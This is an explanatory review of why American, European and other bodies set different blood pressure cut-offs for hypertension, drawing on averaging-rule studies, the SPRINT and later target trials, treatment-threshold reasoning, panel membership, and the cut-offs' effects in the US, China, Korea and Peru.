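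The difference could affect treatment. If later visits gave the same results, a low-risk American patient would start drugs at once at 140/85 but try lifestyle changes first at 137/84.

Lin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in Blood Pressure Classification Using 7 Blood Pressure Estimation Protocols*, measured how often this happens. They used data from a public screening campaign in Taiwan in 2017 and 2018, in which pharmacists asked adults to sit for five minutes and then took three readings at least a minute apart. Of the 81,041 participants, 62,647 had all three readings on record. The researchers applied seven averaging rules to each person's readings: six from guidelines in use at the time and one they proposed themselves.

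The American rule averages all three readings. The ESC rule leaves out the first and averages the other two, on the reasoning that people are often tense at the start. The Japanese rule uses two consecutive readings that are close in value. The NICE rule uses a single reading if it is below 140/90, and otherwise uses a lower one from the repeats. The researchers' own rule averages the two readings with the lowest systolic pressure.

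Average systolic pressure fell from 128.4 on the first reading to 125.6 on the third. But among people whose three systolic readings all differed, the first was the highest in only 54%. Leaving out the first reading therefore lowers the result for many people and raises it for some others.

Lin and colleagues held the cut-offs fixed and found that 31.6% of people changed category under at least one of the seven rules with the European categories (ESC 2018), compared with 26.2% with the American ones. The European scheme probably produced more changes because it had six categories rather than four, and so more boundaries to cross.

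Those percentages count anyone whose category differed under any of the seven rules, but no patient's doctor uses all seven. The American and ESC rules disagreed for 9.6% of people with the American categories and 11.6% with the European ones. The NICE and ESC rules disagreed more often, for 21.6% and 25.6% respectively.

Lin and colleagues applied two sets of cut-offs to the same people, so their data also show how much the averaging rule matters compared with the cut-off. The table gives the percentage of people at or above each cut-off, calculated from the study's counts.

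| Averaging rule | 140/90 or more | 130/80 or more |
|---|---|---|
| American (ACC) | 25.3% | 55.7% |
| ESC | 24.1% | 54.5% |
| ISH | 23.7% | 54.8% |
| Chinese | 26.2% | 56.4% |
| Japanese | 25.6% | 55.8% |
| NICE | 23.5% | 59.4% |
| Lowest two (Lin and colleagues) | 22.3% | 52.3% |

Moving the cut-off from 140/90 to 130/80 adds about 30 percentage points to the share of people labelled hypertensive under the American rule. Switching from the American rule to the ESC's changes that share by just over one point at either cut-off. The largest gap between any two guideline rules is under 3 points at 140/90 and about 5 at 130/80.

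NICE's results show why a body should check the averaging rule before borrowing a cut-off. NICE's rule puts fewer people above 140/90 than any other guideline's rule, but more people above 130/80. A first reading of 138/84 is below NICE's cut-off, so the doctor has no reason to repeat it, and the patient counts as above 130/80 even if a second reading would have been 128/78. The rule works as intended with a cut-off of 140/90 but overstates hypertension with a lower one.

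Lin and colleagues recommend their own rule because the two lowest readings tend to be close together and the rule labels fewer people hypertensive. Neither reason establishes that the rule is more accurate. They had no ambulatory readings to compare it with, and they did not follow people to see who later had a heart attack or stroke. They also measured everyone on a single occasion. Guidelines normally require repeat visits, which could change how often the rules disagree.

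### The dispute over SPRINT's readings

SPRINT, a large American trial, compared a systolic target below 120 with one below 140. Its staff used an automated device that took three readings after a quiet rest, and in many clinics they left the patient alone while it ran. Critics argued that this produced lower readings than an ordinary appointment would, so a SPRINT reading of 120 might correspond to a higher reading in everyday practice.

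Using the trial's target without its measurement method could have serious consequences for a patient. Suppose her systolic pressure reads 8 mmHg higher at a hurried appointment than it would under the trial's procedure. If her doctor adds drugs until the hurried reading falls below 120, her pressure by the trial's method would be below 112. She would get more intensive treatment than the trial's target required, with a greater chance of side effects such as dizziness.

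The evidence is mixed on whether leaving the patient alone lowers the reading. Jones and colleagues report that unattended automated readings are lower, on average, than readings a clinician takes by a standard procedure. But the few randomised trials that compared automated readings with and without a clinician present typically found no difference, as long as staff followed the procedure. SPRINT's investigators later found that some of its clinics had kept staff in the room, and that patients there benefited about as much from the lower target as patients at other clinics. The rest period, the posture and the automatic repeats may therefore matter more than whether staff are present.

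That answers only part of the criticism, because many ordinary clinics do not follow a standard procedure. In an editor's note to the summary by Buelt and colleagues, the family doctor Michael Arnold objects that the 2017 American cut-off of 130/80 rested mainly on a few well-controlled trials whose conditions are hard to reproduce. He quotes another physician, Michael LeFevre, who was particularly concerned that doctors would apply the label based on the latest routine reading. The American guideline tells doctors to confirm the diagnosis by monitoring blood pressure outside the clinic, but Arnold points out that such monitoring is not available everywhere.

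Guideline writers have dealt with the problem in two ways. In 2020, the professional society Hypertension Canada set a separate cut-off for automated clinic readings, which BMJ Best Practice lists as 135/85, 5 mmHg below the usual 140/90. The international kidney organisation KDIGO instead kept the trial's number and specified the method. Kanbay and colleagues note that KDIGO's suggested systolic target of below 120 for people with chronic kidney disease applies to standardised clinic measurement.

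Neither approach gives doctors a reliable way to convert an old routine reading into a SPRINT reading. Unattended readings match home and ambulatory pressure on average, but Jones and colleagues report large differences within individual patients. Subtracting 5 or 10 from everyone's routine reading would therefore be too much for some patients and too little for others. To use SPRINT's target, a doctor has to measure pressure much as SPRINT did. Similarly, anyone comparing two AI evaluation results needs to know the test conditions.

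Equipment adds further uncertainty. Most automatic cuffs detect the average pressure in the artery and use the manufacturer's private formula to estimate the systolic and diastolic figures. According to a 2021 position paper cited by Asayama and colleagues, only about 10% of some 4,000 devices on the market had passed proper accuracy tests.

### How much disagreement would a shared cut-off leave?

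If the AHA/ACC and the European societies agreed on one clinic cut-off, most of the difference in how many people they label hypertensive would disappear. In the Taiwanese data, the choice between 130/80 and 140/90 changed the label of about 30 people in 100. With a shared cut-off, the totals under the American and ESC averaging rules would differ by only about one person in 100.

Around one person in ten would still fall into a different category depending on which of those two rules the doctor used, though not all of them would cross the line into hypertension. Only people within a few mmHg of a cut-off risk conflicting labels, because the highest and lowest of the seven estimates for the same person differed by an average of 4.8 mmHg systolic.

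Confirmation rules could matter more than averaging for older patients. Asayama and colleagues found white-coat hypertension in 2.2% of untreated people aged 18 to 30 and 19.5% of those aged 70 or over. A medical society that accepts repeated clinic readings could label many of these older people hypertensive, while one that requires home or ambulatory readings would not. Some would have normal clinic pressure by their second visit, so the disagreement would be smaller than 19.5%, but no study cited here measures it.

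## Why did the bodies draw different lines from much the same evidence?

The societies label different numbers of people hypertensive mostly because they use different cut-offs, although their panels read largely the same research. That research shows that higher pressure is more dangerous and that lowering it prevents many heart attacks and strokes. It does not identify a pressure at which hypertension begins, so each panel had to choose one.

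### Risk rises without a boundary

In its 2002 paper, *Age-specific relevance of usual blood pressure to vascular mortality*, the Prospective Studies Collaboration found that the risk of death doubles with every 20 mmHg rise at ages 40 to 69. The researchers pooled individual records from 61 studies, covering one million adults with no known vascular disease when they joined. About 56,000 of them later died of stroke, heart disease or another vascular cause. The researchers had little data below 115/75, so the danger may continue below that level.

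A later Chinese study, *Age-specific association between blood pressure and vascular and non-vascular chronic diseases*, analysed almost half a million adults. Each additional 10 mmHg of systolic pressure was associated with a 36% higher risk of major vascular disease, and the researchers found no threshold down to at least 120 mmHg. A 20 mmHg difference therefore corresponds to about 1.85 times the risk (1.36 × 1.36), close to the doubling in the older data.

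In the 2002 analysis, a given difference in blood pressure was associated with a proportional difference in death rates about half as large at ages 80 to 89 as at ages 40 to 49. But older people die of heart disease and stroke far more often, so the same difference in pressure was associated with more extra deaths per year in the older group. A panel could therefore conclude that blood pressure matters less in old age if it compared proportions, or more if it counted deaths.

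Townsend (2025), in *Debate on the 2025 Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation, and Management*, argues the case against parts of the American guideline. He points out that if risk doubles every 20 mmHg, each further reduction of that size prevents fewer deaths than the one before. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 dies each year at a systolic pressure of 120, 2 at 140, 4 at 160 and 8 at 180. Lowering pressure from 180 to 160 would prevent four deaths, lowering it from 160 to 140 would prevent two, and lowering it from 140 to 120 would prevent one. Side effects may not become rarer at the same rate, so at some point treatment stops being worthwhile. Townsend defines hypertension as the pressure above which treatment does more good than harm. By that definition, a safer drug could lower the cut-off even if the disease had not changed.

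The example assumes that someone who lowered their blood pressure to 120 with drugs has the same risk as someone whose pressure was 120 all along. Studies that only observe people cannot establish this, because people with high pressure often have other problems too. Researchers have to assign patients to different treatments at random to find out what the drugs do.

Jones and colleagues say they chose and named their categories through a "pragmatic interpretation" of risk and of the benefits in trials. The ESH panel also presents its cut-offs as a practical choice, and calls its definition arbitrary.

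### How the cut-offs moved

Flacco, Minoia and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Blood Pressure Thresholds and Targets over Time*, traced the thresholds through 32 guidelines. Until the 1970s, doctors relied mainly on diastolic pressure and usually set the limit at 100. The first official American guideline, issued by the Joint National Committee (JNC) in 1977, advised drug treatment at a diastolic pressure of 105 or more. A year later, the World Health Organization (WHO) defined hypertension as 160/95 or more.

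These numbers fell as researchers tested treatment in people with milder disease. The US Veterans Administration reported trial results for patients with diastolic pressures of 115 to 129 in 1967, and for those at 90 to 114 in 1970. In 1984 the JNC lowered its treatment threshold to a diastolic pressure of 95. In 1993 the JNC and a joint panel of the WHO and ISH both defined hypertension as 140/90.

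European guidelines have defined hypertension as 140/90 or higher since their first edition in 2003. In the United States, the JNC began calling 120–139/80–89 "prehypertension" that same year, which Townsend says caused a lot of controversy. The JNC's last report, in 2014, advised starting drugs at 140/90, or at a systolic pressure of 150 for older people. The AHA and ACC then took over as the main source of American guidance, and in 2017 they lowered the threshold for hypertension to 130/80.

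Americans and Europeans therefore used the same definition for more than twenty years, until the Americans changed theirs. Flacco and colleagues report that the 2017 panel relied mainly on SPRINT, the trial whose measurement method was disputed.

### What the trials of lower targets found

SPRINT is one of several trials that randomly assigned patients to a lower or higher systolic target. Doctors adjusted each patient's drugs to reach the target, and researchers counted heart attacks, strokes and related events. The table shows the lower-target group first in each comparison.

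| Trial | Participants | Systolic targets | Average systolic pressure reached | Main outcome, per 100 people per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCORD (2010) | 4,733 people with type 2 diabetes, North America | Under 120 or under 140 | 119.3 and 133.5 | 1.87 and 2.09 |
| SPRINT (2015) | 9,361 people at high risk, without diabetes or past stroke, United States | Under 120 or under 140 | 121.4 and 136.2 | 1.77 and 2.40 |
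| STEP (2021) | People aged 60 to 80, China | 110 to 130 or 130 to 150 | 127.5 and 135.3 | 1.0 and 1.4 |
| ESPRIT (2024) | 11,255 people at high risk, China | Under 120 or under 140 | 119.1 and 134.8 | 2.85 and 3.26 |
| BPROAD (2024) | More than 12,000 people with type 2 diabetes, China | Under 120 or under 140 | 121.6 and 133.2 | 1.65 and 2.09 |

The trials counted different events in their main outcomes, so the rates are comparable within a row but not between rows.

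SPRINT's organisers ended the treatment comparison early, after a median of 3.3 years, because the lower target was clearly preventing events. The NHS's *Final Report of a Trial of Intensive versus Standard Blood-Pressure Control*, a short summary of the full results, reports that the lower target reduced the main outcome by 27%, and that the annual death rate was 1.06% with the lower target and 1.41% with the standard one. The lower target also caused more fainting, abnormally low pressure and acute kidney injury. Among people whose kidneys were healthy at the start, 3.8% of the lower-target group had a marked decline in kidney function, compared with 1.1% of the standard-target group.

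ACCORD had tested the same two targets in people with diabetes five years earlier, and its results were much less clear. *Timeline of History of Hypertension Treatment* reports that the difference in the main outcome could easily be due to chance, with a plausible range from a 27% reduction to a 6% increase. Strokes fell from 0.53% to 0.32% a year, but deaths from all causes did not fall. Serious side effects of the drugs affected 3.3% of the lower-target group and 1.3% of the higher-target group.

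ACCORD may have been too small to detect a real benefit. Townsend reports that the trial's planners expected about 4% of the higher-target group to have an event each year, but only 2.09% did. *Preventing the Progression of Prehypertension to Hypertension* argues that ACCORD's results were in line with earlier research. Coronary disease fell by 13%, compared with the 22% predicted by a pooled analysis of 71 studies, and strokes fell by as much as predicted. One panel could therefore cite ACCORD as evidence that a lower target does not help people with diabetes, and another as weak evidence that it does.

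BPROAD later tested the same targets in more than twice as many people with diabetes, and the lower target reduced the main outcome by 21%. *New pharmacological agents and novel cardiovascular pharmacotherapy strategies in 2024* reports that low blood pressure with symptoms and high blood potassium were more common in the lower-target group. *Intensive vs standard blood pressure control in adults with type 2 diabetes* (2026), which pooled the diabetes trials, found fewer cardiovascular events with intensive treatment but no clear reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The trials' results on serious side effects differed, largely because of ACCORD.

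STEP and ESPRIT also favoured lower targets. In ESPRIT, 9.7% of the lower-target group had a main-outcome event over 3.4 years, compared with 11.1% of the other group. Fainting recorded as a serious adverse event was rare but three times as common in the lower-target group, with 24 cases against 8. Serious kidney decline, defined by a combined measure, occurred in 3% of the lower-target group and 1.8% of the other group.

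### How serious are the side effects?

*Systolic blood pressure targets below 120 mm Hg*, a pooled analysis, found abnormally low pressure in 0.7% of patients given intensive treatment and 0.3% of those given standard treatment. Fainting occurred in 0.8% and 0.5%, respectively. Jones and colleagues describe the harms as infrequent and usually mild. In a pooled analysis of targets below 130 mm Hg, they report one extra case of low pressure for every 508 people treated.

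Townsend objects that researchers combine heart attacks, strokes, heart failure and cardiovascular deaths into one large number when they report benefits, but list harms such as fainting, falls and kidney injury separately, so each of those numbers is small. He would have liked a combined figure for harms as well.

In ESPRIT, serious adverse events affected 42.1% of the lower-target group and 42.2% of the other group. That count normally includes heart attacks and strokes, which were less common with the lower target, so he also asks which other serious events made up the difference. Chance could account for some of it, because the difference in main-outcome events was small compared with the total number of serious events. But a panel that trusts the short list of recognised side effects will see a better balance of benefit and harm in the lower target than one that suspects the list is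 incomplete.

### Does it matter where a patient starts?

The Blood Pressure Lowering Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled individual records from 48 randomised trials with 344,716 participants. According to Jones and colleagues, it found that lowering systolic pressure by 5 mmHg reduced cardiovascular events by 11% in people who already had cardiovascular disease and by 9% in those who did not. *The “Lower Is Better” Debate in Hypertension Management* (Vijaykumar, 2026) notes that proportional benefits appeared across a wide range of starting pressures.

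This supports the American view that treatment can help people below 140. But the same proportional benefit prevents far fewer events in people at low risk. If 20 in 100 people would have an event over ten years, a 9% reduction prevents 1.8 events, so doctors would have to treat about 56 people to prevent one. If only 3 in 100 would have an event, they would have to treat about 370. Everyone treated may have side effects, whatever their risk.

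The evidence is more direct for people without cardiovascular disease whose pressure is between 140/90 and 159/99. Jones and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 13 trials with 15,266 such patients, in which treatment reduced cardiovascular deaths by 25%, with a plausible range of 2% to 43%. Such research helps explain why all four bodies accept 140/90 as hypertension.

### Why a trial of a target does not settle a cut-off

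SPRINT tested how far doctors should lower blood pressure in people at high risk. But doctors use a diagnostic cut-off to label the blood pressure of any adult, including healthy people who have never taken a drug to lower it.

More than 90% of SPRINT's participants were already taking blood pressure drugs when they joined, so someone who entered with a systolic pressure of 132 had usually reached it with treatment. In the higher-target group, doctors reduced the drugs if systolic pressure fell below 130 at one visit or below 135 at two visits in a row. SPRINT therefore compared lowering systolic pressure towards 120 with holding it at about 135 to 139, and did not test whether an untreated person at 132 should start drugs.

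The trials also provide little evidence about people at low risk. Jones and colleagues report that about 65% of STEP's participants had a ten-year risk of at least 15% on the older Framingham score, and that only this higher-risk group benefited. They acknowledge "limited data" on whether drugs do more good than harm for low-risk people with systolic pressures of 130 to 139.

For these people, the American panel relies partly on PREVER-Prevention, a Brazilian trial. It enrolled 730 adults whose blood pressure remained between 120/80 and 139/89 after three months of lifestyle changes, and gave them either low-dose diuretics (drugs that make the body pass more salt and water) or a placebo for 18 months. Fewer people in the drug group reached 140/90, and the muscle of their heart's main pumping chamber shrank. But a drug that lowers blood pressure will almost always keep some people below 140/90.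 The trial was far too small and short to measure the drugs' effect on heart attacks and strokes. It recorded three heart attacks, two of them in the drug group.

The evidence for the American diastolic cut-off is weaker still. Jones and colleagues write that no trial has enrolled people solely because their diastolic pressure was 80 or more. For people with cardiovascular disease, diabetes or other high risk, they rate the evidence for starting drugs as high quality at a systolic pressure of 130 but limited at a diastolic pressure of 80. The American label for 128/82 comes from the 82, so it depends on the less certain cut-off.

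### What each panel concluded

The American panel responded to the trials by widening the definition of hypertension. The ESC changed its treatment advice but left the definition at 140/90. The ESH also kept that definition and was more cautious about using drugs below 140/90.

The bodies did not all have the same evidence when they wrote their treatment advice, although Virdis, Muiesan and colleagues (2025), in *Hypertension International Guidelines*, summarise the situation as "Same Evidence, Different Recommendations". The ESH published in 2023, before ESPRIT and BPROAD, and the ESC published before BPROAD. The Americans had the results of both trials for their 2025 guideline. Newer evidence cannot explain the different definitions, though, because the Americans adopted 130/80 in 2017, before STEP, ESPRIT or BPROAD had reported.

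Vijaykumar says the bodies disagreed because the American panel emphasised the number of events that treatment could prevent across the population, while the ESC emphasised side effects and whether patients can tolerate the drugs. This explanation fits the ESC's more lenient advice for frail people and those aged 85 or over, but not the targets for most other adults, because the ESC's range of 120 to 129 is entirely below the American limit of 130. The difference in priorities is clearer for low-risk people with readings between 130 and 139, whom only the American panel would eventually treat.

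### A rule for when to treat

In 1980 the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a rule for deciding whether to treat someone who might have a disease. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has it, *B* the benefit of treating someone who does, and *H* the harm of treating someone who does not. The expected benefit of treatment is *p* × *B* and the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *H*. The expected benefit exceeds the expected harm when *p* is greater than *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*), so this is the treatment threshold.

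Blood pressure drugs require a slightly different version, because anyone who takes them may have side effects, including people who avoid a stroke. The doctor should treat when:

**risk × relative reduction × value of an avoided event > harm of treatment**

Here, risk is the patient's chance of a cardiovascular event within ten years if untreated, and relative reduction is the share of those events that the drugs prevent. Harm includes side effects, cost and the inconvenience of taking pills for years. If we measure harm on a scale where avoiding one event is worth 1, the risk cut-off is harm divided by relative reduction.

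In an invented example, two panels agree that drugs prevent 20% of cardiovascular events. The first thinks that treating 100 people for ten years does as much harm as 1.5 events, so its cut-off is 0.015 ÷ 0.20, or 7.5%. The second puts the harm at 2 events, so its cut-off is 0.02 ÷ 0.20, or 10%.

Among 100 patients with a ten-year risk of 8.5%, 8.5 would have an event without treatment, and drugs would prevent 1.7 of those events. The first panel would treat these patients because 1.7 is more than 1.5, and the second would not because 1.7 is less than 2. Both panels accept the same trial results and do the arithmetic correctly. They disagree only about how bad it is to take the drugs, which a trial cannot settle.

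The cut-off also depends on the size of the expected benefit. At the pooled rate of 9% fewer events for each 5 mmHg, a drug that lowers pressure by 10 mmHg would prevent about 17% of events. The first panel's cut-off would then rise from 7.5% to about 8.7%, even if its view of harm stayed the same.

The invented figures reproduce the American and ESC risk cut-offs, but the real cut-offs use different risk scores, and the American panel did not reach its number this way. Jones and colleagues chose 7.5% on PREVENT because it roughly matches 15% on the Framingham score, one of the ways to qualify for SPRINT. The 7.5% level also marks the top quarter of risk, for a given age and sex, among American adults with untreated systolic pressures of 130 to 139. Matching a trial's entry rule keeps treatment close to the people researchers tested it in, but it does not establish that benefit starts to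 exceed harm at that level.

The formula gives a cut-off for risk but not for blood pressure. If drugs reduce risk by the same proportion at every starting pressure, pressure matters only because it contributes to the patient's overall risk. Taken literally, the formula could mean prescribing blood pressure drugs to a high-risk person with a reading of 118/68. None of the four bodies goes that far, so each also needs a minimum pressure for treatment and has to choose it on other grounds.

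### Do the panels grade evidence differently?

Townsend calculates that only 16% of the ESC's recommendations and 22% of the American ones received the top grade for both strength and quality of evidence. Most of the advice in each guideline therefore involves some judgement about incomplete evidence.

The American grades for low-risk people are hard to reconcile. The panel strongly recommends drugs for them if lifestyle changes fail, but only weakly recommends a target below 130, saying that this "may be reasonable". It cites PREVER for both recommendations. A doctor following the guideline would confidently prescribe a drug to reach a target that the panel is much less sure about.

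Virdis and colleagues object that no direct evidence supports drugs for low-risk patients with readings below 140/90, and that treating them may be poor value for money. The American panel argues that lifestyle changes often fail or do not last, that blood pressure tends to rise with age, and that longer exposure to high pressure does more damage. These are plausible reasons to treat early, but nobody has yet run a trial large and long enough to test them in low-risk people.

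Flacco and colleagues recommend that societies standardise how they assess evidence. That would make it easier to see when a strong recommendation rests on weak research. But two panels could still choose different cut-offs, because a shared way of assessing evidence would not settle how to weigh a prevented stroke against years of taking pills.

### Populations and resources

Flacco and colleagues report that European societies began writing their own guidelines partly because of Europe's older population and good access to care. Virdis and colleagues attribute the stricter American definition to national health policy and American doctors' desire for more urgent prevention. They note that hypertension is more common in the United States even by the European definition, at 46% of adults compared with 37%.

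A country with more high blood pressure has good reason to spend more on prevention. But under the treatment rule, having more high-risk people increases the number who qualify for drugs without changing the level of risk at which an individual benefits. Population differences also cannot explain why the ESC and ESH disagree, since both advise doctors in Europe. And panels on both sides of the Atlantic use evidence from Chinese patients, which would make little sense if they thought results applied only to the population studied.

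Resources can change the threshold itself. If a clinic has few drugs, treating a low-risk patient may leave none for someone at higher risk. That adds to the harms weighed in the rule and so raises the threshold. This is consistent with the ISH's advice to delay drugs for some patients where supplies are short.

### Who sits on the panels

A lower cut-off could increase drug sales, so financial interests are an obvious concern. The American rules require committee members to abstain from votes that involve their industry ties. Most of the combination pills that Jones and colleagues list are also sold as cheap generics, which weakens the commercial motive but doesn't remove it. None of the reviews cited here shows that industry money determined any body's cut-off.

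Panel members may also be attached to their own research. The American Academy of Family Physicians raised this concern in December 2017, when it declined to endorse the new American guideline and continued to support the JNC's 2014 report. It pointed out that Paul Whelton, who chaired the guideline panel, had also chaired SPRINT's steering committee. It also objected that the panel had given SPRINT too much weight and that much of the guideline did not rest on a systematic review.

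The 2025 guideline addresses part of this criticism. Jones and colleagues say that the AHA and ACC commission independent reviews of the most important questions when no authoritative review exists. They can now also cite STEP, ESPRIT and BPROAD, which support lower targets for high-risk people independently of SPRINT. They have no comparable evidence for low-risk people. Whelton remained on the committee and led the pooled analysis that the guideline cites first for its systolic target. The academy is not among the organisations that endorsed the 2025 guideline, though that alone does not mean it refused.

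Some of the critics also have a stake in the argument. Townsend served on the JNC panel that kept 140/90 in 2014, and two of the four people who wrote the Virdis editorial also helped write the ESH guideline. Their objections may still be right, but the people who know this evidence best have often helped write one of the competing guidelines.

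## What did the disagreement change, and has it narrowed?

When the American panel lowered its cut-off to 130/80 in 2017, about 31 million more adults in the United States met the definition of hypertension, but the panel advised only about 4 million more to take drugs. These figures follow from *Potential U.S. Population Impact of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart* (Muntner, Carey and colleagues, 2017), which applied the new guideline and the JNC's 2003 guideline to the same 9,623 adults. They had taken part in a national survey from 2011 to 2014, in which staff took three readings from each person.

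The share of adults classified as having hypertension rose from 31.9% to 45.6%, while the share recommended drugs rose from 34.3% to 36.2%. The 2003 guideline recommended drugs for slightly more people than it classified as hypertensive because its threshold for drugs was 130/80 for people with diabetes or kidney disease.

The second rise was small because the 2017 panel recommended drugs for people with readings between 130/80 and 139/89 only if they were at high risk. About 21 million people, or 9.4% of adults, got the label and advice about diet and exercise, but no recommendation to take drugs.

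The new guideline also affected people already taking blood pressure drugs. The share of them with blood pressure above the goal was 39.0% under the 2003 goals and 53.4% under the 2017 goals, so about one treated patient in seven went from meeting the goal to missing it without any change in blood pressure.

The 2017 estimates no longer reflect American advice, because the 2025 guideline extended drug treatment to low-risk people whose lifestyle changes fail. That group includes many of the 21 million. So a label that changes little at first may matter more once treatment advice changes.

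### The two cut-offs in other countries

Researchers outside the United States have applied the American definition to their own populations and found larger effects. *Blood Pressure Control and Cardiovascular Outcomes* reports that 5.6 million more South Koreans would have hypertension under that definition. *Hypertension Subtypes, Mortality Risk, and Differential Effects Between Two Hypertension Guidelines* (Mai, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines Chinese adults aged 45 and over who were not taking blood pressure drugs. *Trends in the hypertension care cascade under dual guideline criteria in Peru* (Ballena-Caicedo and Vera-Ponce, 2026) uses eleven annual surveys covering 238,738 adults.

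| Population | Hypertension at 140/90 | Hypertension at 130/80 | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, all adults | 31.9% | 45.6% | 13.7 |
| South Korea, adults | 30.4% | 49.2% | 18.8 |
| Peru, adults, 2024 | 22.2% | 42.9% | 20.7 |
| China, untreated adults aged 45 and over | 26.1% | 47.3% | 21.2 |

The countries' percentages are not directly comparable, because the Chinese figures exclude people on treatment and the Peruvian figures include anyone who has ever been diagnosed. But within each country, the lower cut-off labels 14 to 21 more people in every 100 as hypertensive. Most surveys of this kind measure people on a single day, so they probably overstate hypertension at both cut-offs.

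In China the American guideline would also have greatly increased drug treatment. When the figures that Mai and colleagues give for each type of hypertension are added up, the Chinese guideline advised drugs for about 23% of the untreated group and the 2017 American guideline for about 37%, a difference of some 61 million people. The increase in the United States was much smaller, partly because Muntner and colleagues included people already on drugs, who would stay on them under both guidelines. The Chinese group was also older, and Mai and colleagues counted everyone aged 65 or over with stage 1 hypertension as eligible for drugs.

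*Status of Hypertension in Tehran* also reports a large difference, with 21.9% of adults there candidates for drugs under the 2017 guideline and 12.2% under the JNC's 2014 report. The gap is wider than it would be against the 2003 guideline, because the 2014 report recommended drugs for fewer older people. A country that adopted the American cut-off could not assume that its drug bill would rise as little as the first estimates suggested for the United States.

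Mai and colleagues also examined deaths in a second group of 22,184 untreated Chinese adults, followed for a median of about six years. People with high diastolic pressure but normal systolic pressure had a 34% higher risk of death when "high" meant 90 or more. When it meant 80 or more, their risk was 15% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Deaths over six years in fairly young adults are a limited measure of harm because they leave out strokes and heart attacks that people survive, but the finding still adds to the doubts about the diastolic cut-off of 80.

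### How the cut-off changes the picture in Peru

The choice of cut-off can also change what a government concludes about its health system. In Peru in 2024, 53.6% of people with hypertension by the ESH's definition knew about their condition, compared with 27.7% by the American definition. Doctors had diagnosed the same people in both cases, about 12% of all adults, but the American definition counted almost twice as many people as having hypertension, so the percentage was lower.

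The two definitions also give different trends. After adjusting for age, Ballena-Caicedo and Vera-Ponce found no clear change in hypertension between 2014 and 2024 by the ESH's definition, but an average rise of 1.9% a year by the American one. Average systolic pressure fell over the decade, from 123.1 to 119.5, while average diastolic pressure rose from about 72 to 75.9. More people therefore had a diastolic pressure in the 80s, which counts as hypertension only under the American definition. The gap between men and women also depends on the definition. Hypertension was 6 percentage points more common in men at 140/90, and almost 17 points more common at 130/80.

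Ballena-Caicedo and Vera-Ponce warn that adopting the lower cut-off without adding clinics and staff would put more strain on a country's primary care. Even by the ESH's higher cut-off, only 19.1% of people with hypertension in Peru had a pressure below 140/90 with treatment.

### Does the label itself improve anyone's health?

These studies count how many people receive a label but don't show how the label affects them. People with a diagnosis have higher blood pressure than people without one, so a simple comparison of their health would be misleading. Pedron, Hanselmann and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *The effect of population-based blood pressure screening on long-term cardiometabolic morbidity*, using data from Augsburg, Germany.

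Between 1984 and 2001, researchers there measured the blood pressure of thousands of residents and posted them the results about two weeks later. Anyone at 140/90 or more also received a notice that they had hypertension and should see a doctor. Blood pressure varies so much from moment to moment that chance largely decides whether a person near the cut-off gets a reading of 139 or 141. Pedron and colleagues could therefore compare people just below the cut-off with people just above it almost as if someone had assigned the notices at random. This method is called regression discontinuity.

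The study started with 14,592 people who had no history of heart attack or stroke and were not taking blood pressure drugs. Over almost 17 years, people just above the cut-off had about the same rate of cardiovascular events as people just below it. The estimated rate was 2% higher, but the plausible range ran from 36% lower to 64% higher, so the study could have missed a worthwhile benefit.

The blood pressure results are more informative. About seven years after the letter, the two groups' average systolic pressure differed by 0.2 mmHg, and the data are hard to reconcile with a lasting fall of more than about 2.4 mmHg. People who had received the diagnosis were no more likely than those who hadn't to report ever having been diagnosed.

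Pedron and colleagues suggest several reasons. The letter may have been too easy to ignore, and some people just below the threshold may have noticed how close they were and acted anyway. Many German doctors at the time also did not treat pressures near 140/90, because an older threshold of 160/95 was still in use.

Studies with the same design in China and South Africa found lower blood pressure two years after a diagnosis. Field workers there told people their results in person, explained the dangers and encouraged them to get treatment. These conversations may explain the difference from the German results, but so may the setting, because Germans with undiagnosed hypertension were more likely to find out from a doctor anyway.

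All of this evidence concerns people near 140/90. None of the studies cited here made a similar comparison of people on either side of 130/80, which would show what the newer American label does. The studies also did not measure whether the label makes people anxious. Pedron and colleagues name psychological burden as a possible harm that researchers should investigate. This possible harm matters most for low-risk people between 130 and 139, because they have the least to gain from treatment.

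### What happened to treatment after 2017

*Impact of the 2017 ACC/AHA hypertension guidelines on antihypertensive prescribing* (Jafari, 2026) compared American prescriptions in the five years up to 2017 with those in the following five. It used national survey data on 29,901 adults already taking blood pressure drugs. The share taking angiotensin receptor blockers, common drugs that relax the arteries, rose from 18% to 26%. The share taking pills that combine two drugs fell from 22% to 16%, although the 2017 guideline recommended such pills for many people.

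The study had no comparison group, so the guideline may not have caused either change. Prices, patents and habits also affect what doctors prescribe. Everyone in the study was already on treatment, so it cannot show whether the new cut-off led more people to start. But the fall in combination pills shows that practice can move in the opposite direction from what a guideline recommends.

Bress, Colantonio and colleagues (2019), in *Potential Cardiovascular Disease Events Prevented with Adoption of the 2017 American College*, used a model to estimate the national effect of the 2017 goals on heart attacks and strokes, which nobody has measured. In their model, if American adults reached those goals and stayed there for ten years, they would have 3.0 million fewer cardiovascular events than if their blood pressures stayed the same, but nearly 3.3 million more serious side effects. The totals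 are similar, but a stroke and a fainting episode are not equally bad, so the comparison depends on how much weight each gets.

Bress and colleagues also estimated that reaching the 2017 goals would prevent only 0.5 million more events than reaching the 2003 goals. About five-sixths of the estimated benefit would therefore come from meeting the 2003 goals, which American doctors had accepted for years. These estimates have wide ranges, but they agree with the evidence from Peru that failure to diagnose and treat people at the higher cut-off does more damage than the dispute over the lower one.

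### The 2022 attempt at harmonisation

In August 2022, leading figures from both sides published a joint comparison of the 2017 American guideline and the 2018 European one, *Harmonization of the American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association and European Society* (Whelton, Carey and colleagues, 2022). They found "substantial concordance" and said the two guidelines were closer than their predecessors had been. They called the cut-off for diagnosis the most notable difference. They asked for more harmonisation in future editions, arguing that it would draw attention to the guidelines' shared advice and could help improve treatment worldwide.

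Whelton and his co-authors were unusually well placed to bring the documents together. The co-authors included Giuseppe Mancia and Bryan Williams, who had led the European panel, and Reinhold Kreutz, who was about to lead the ESH's 2023 guideline with Mancia.

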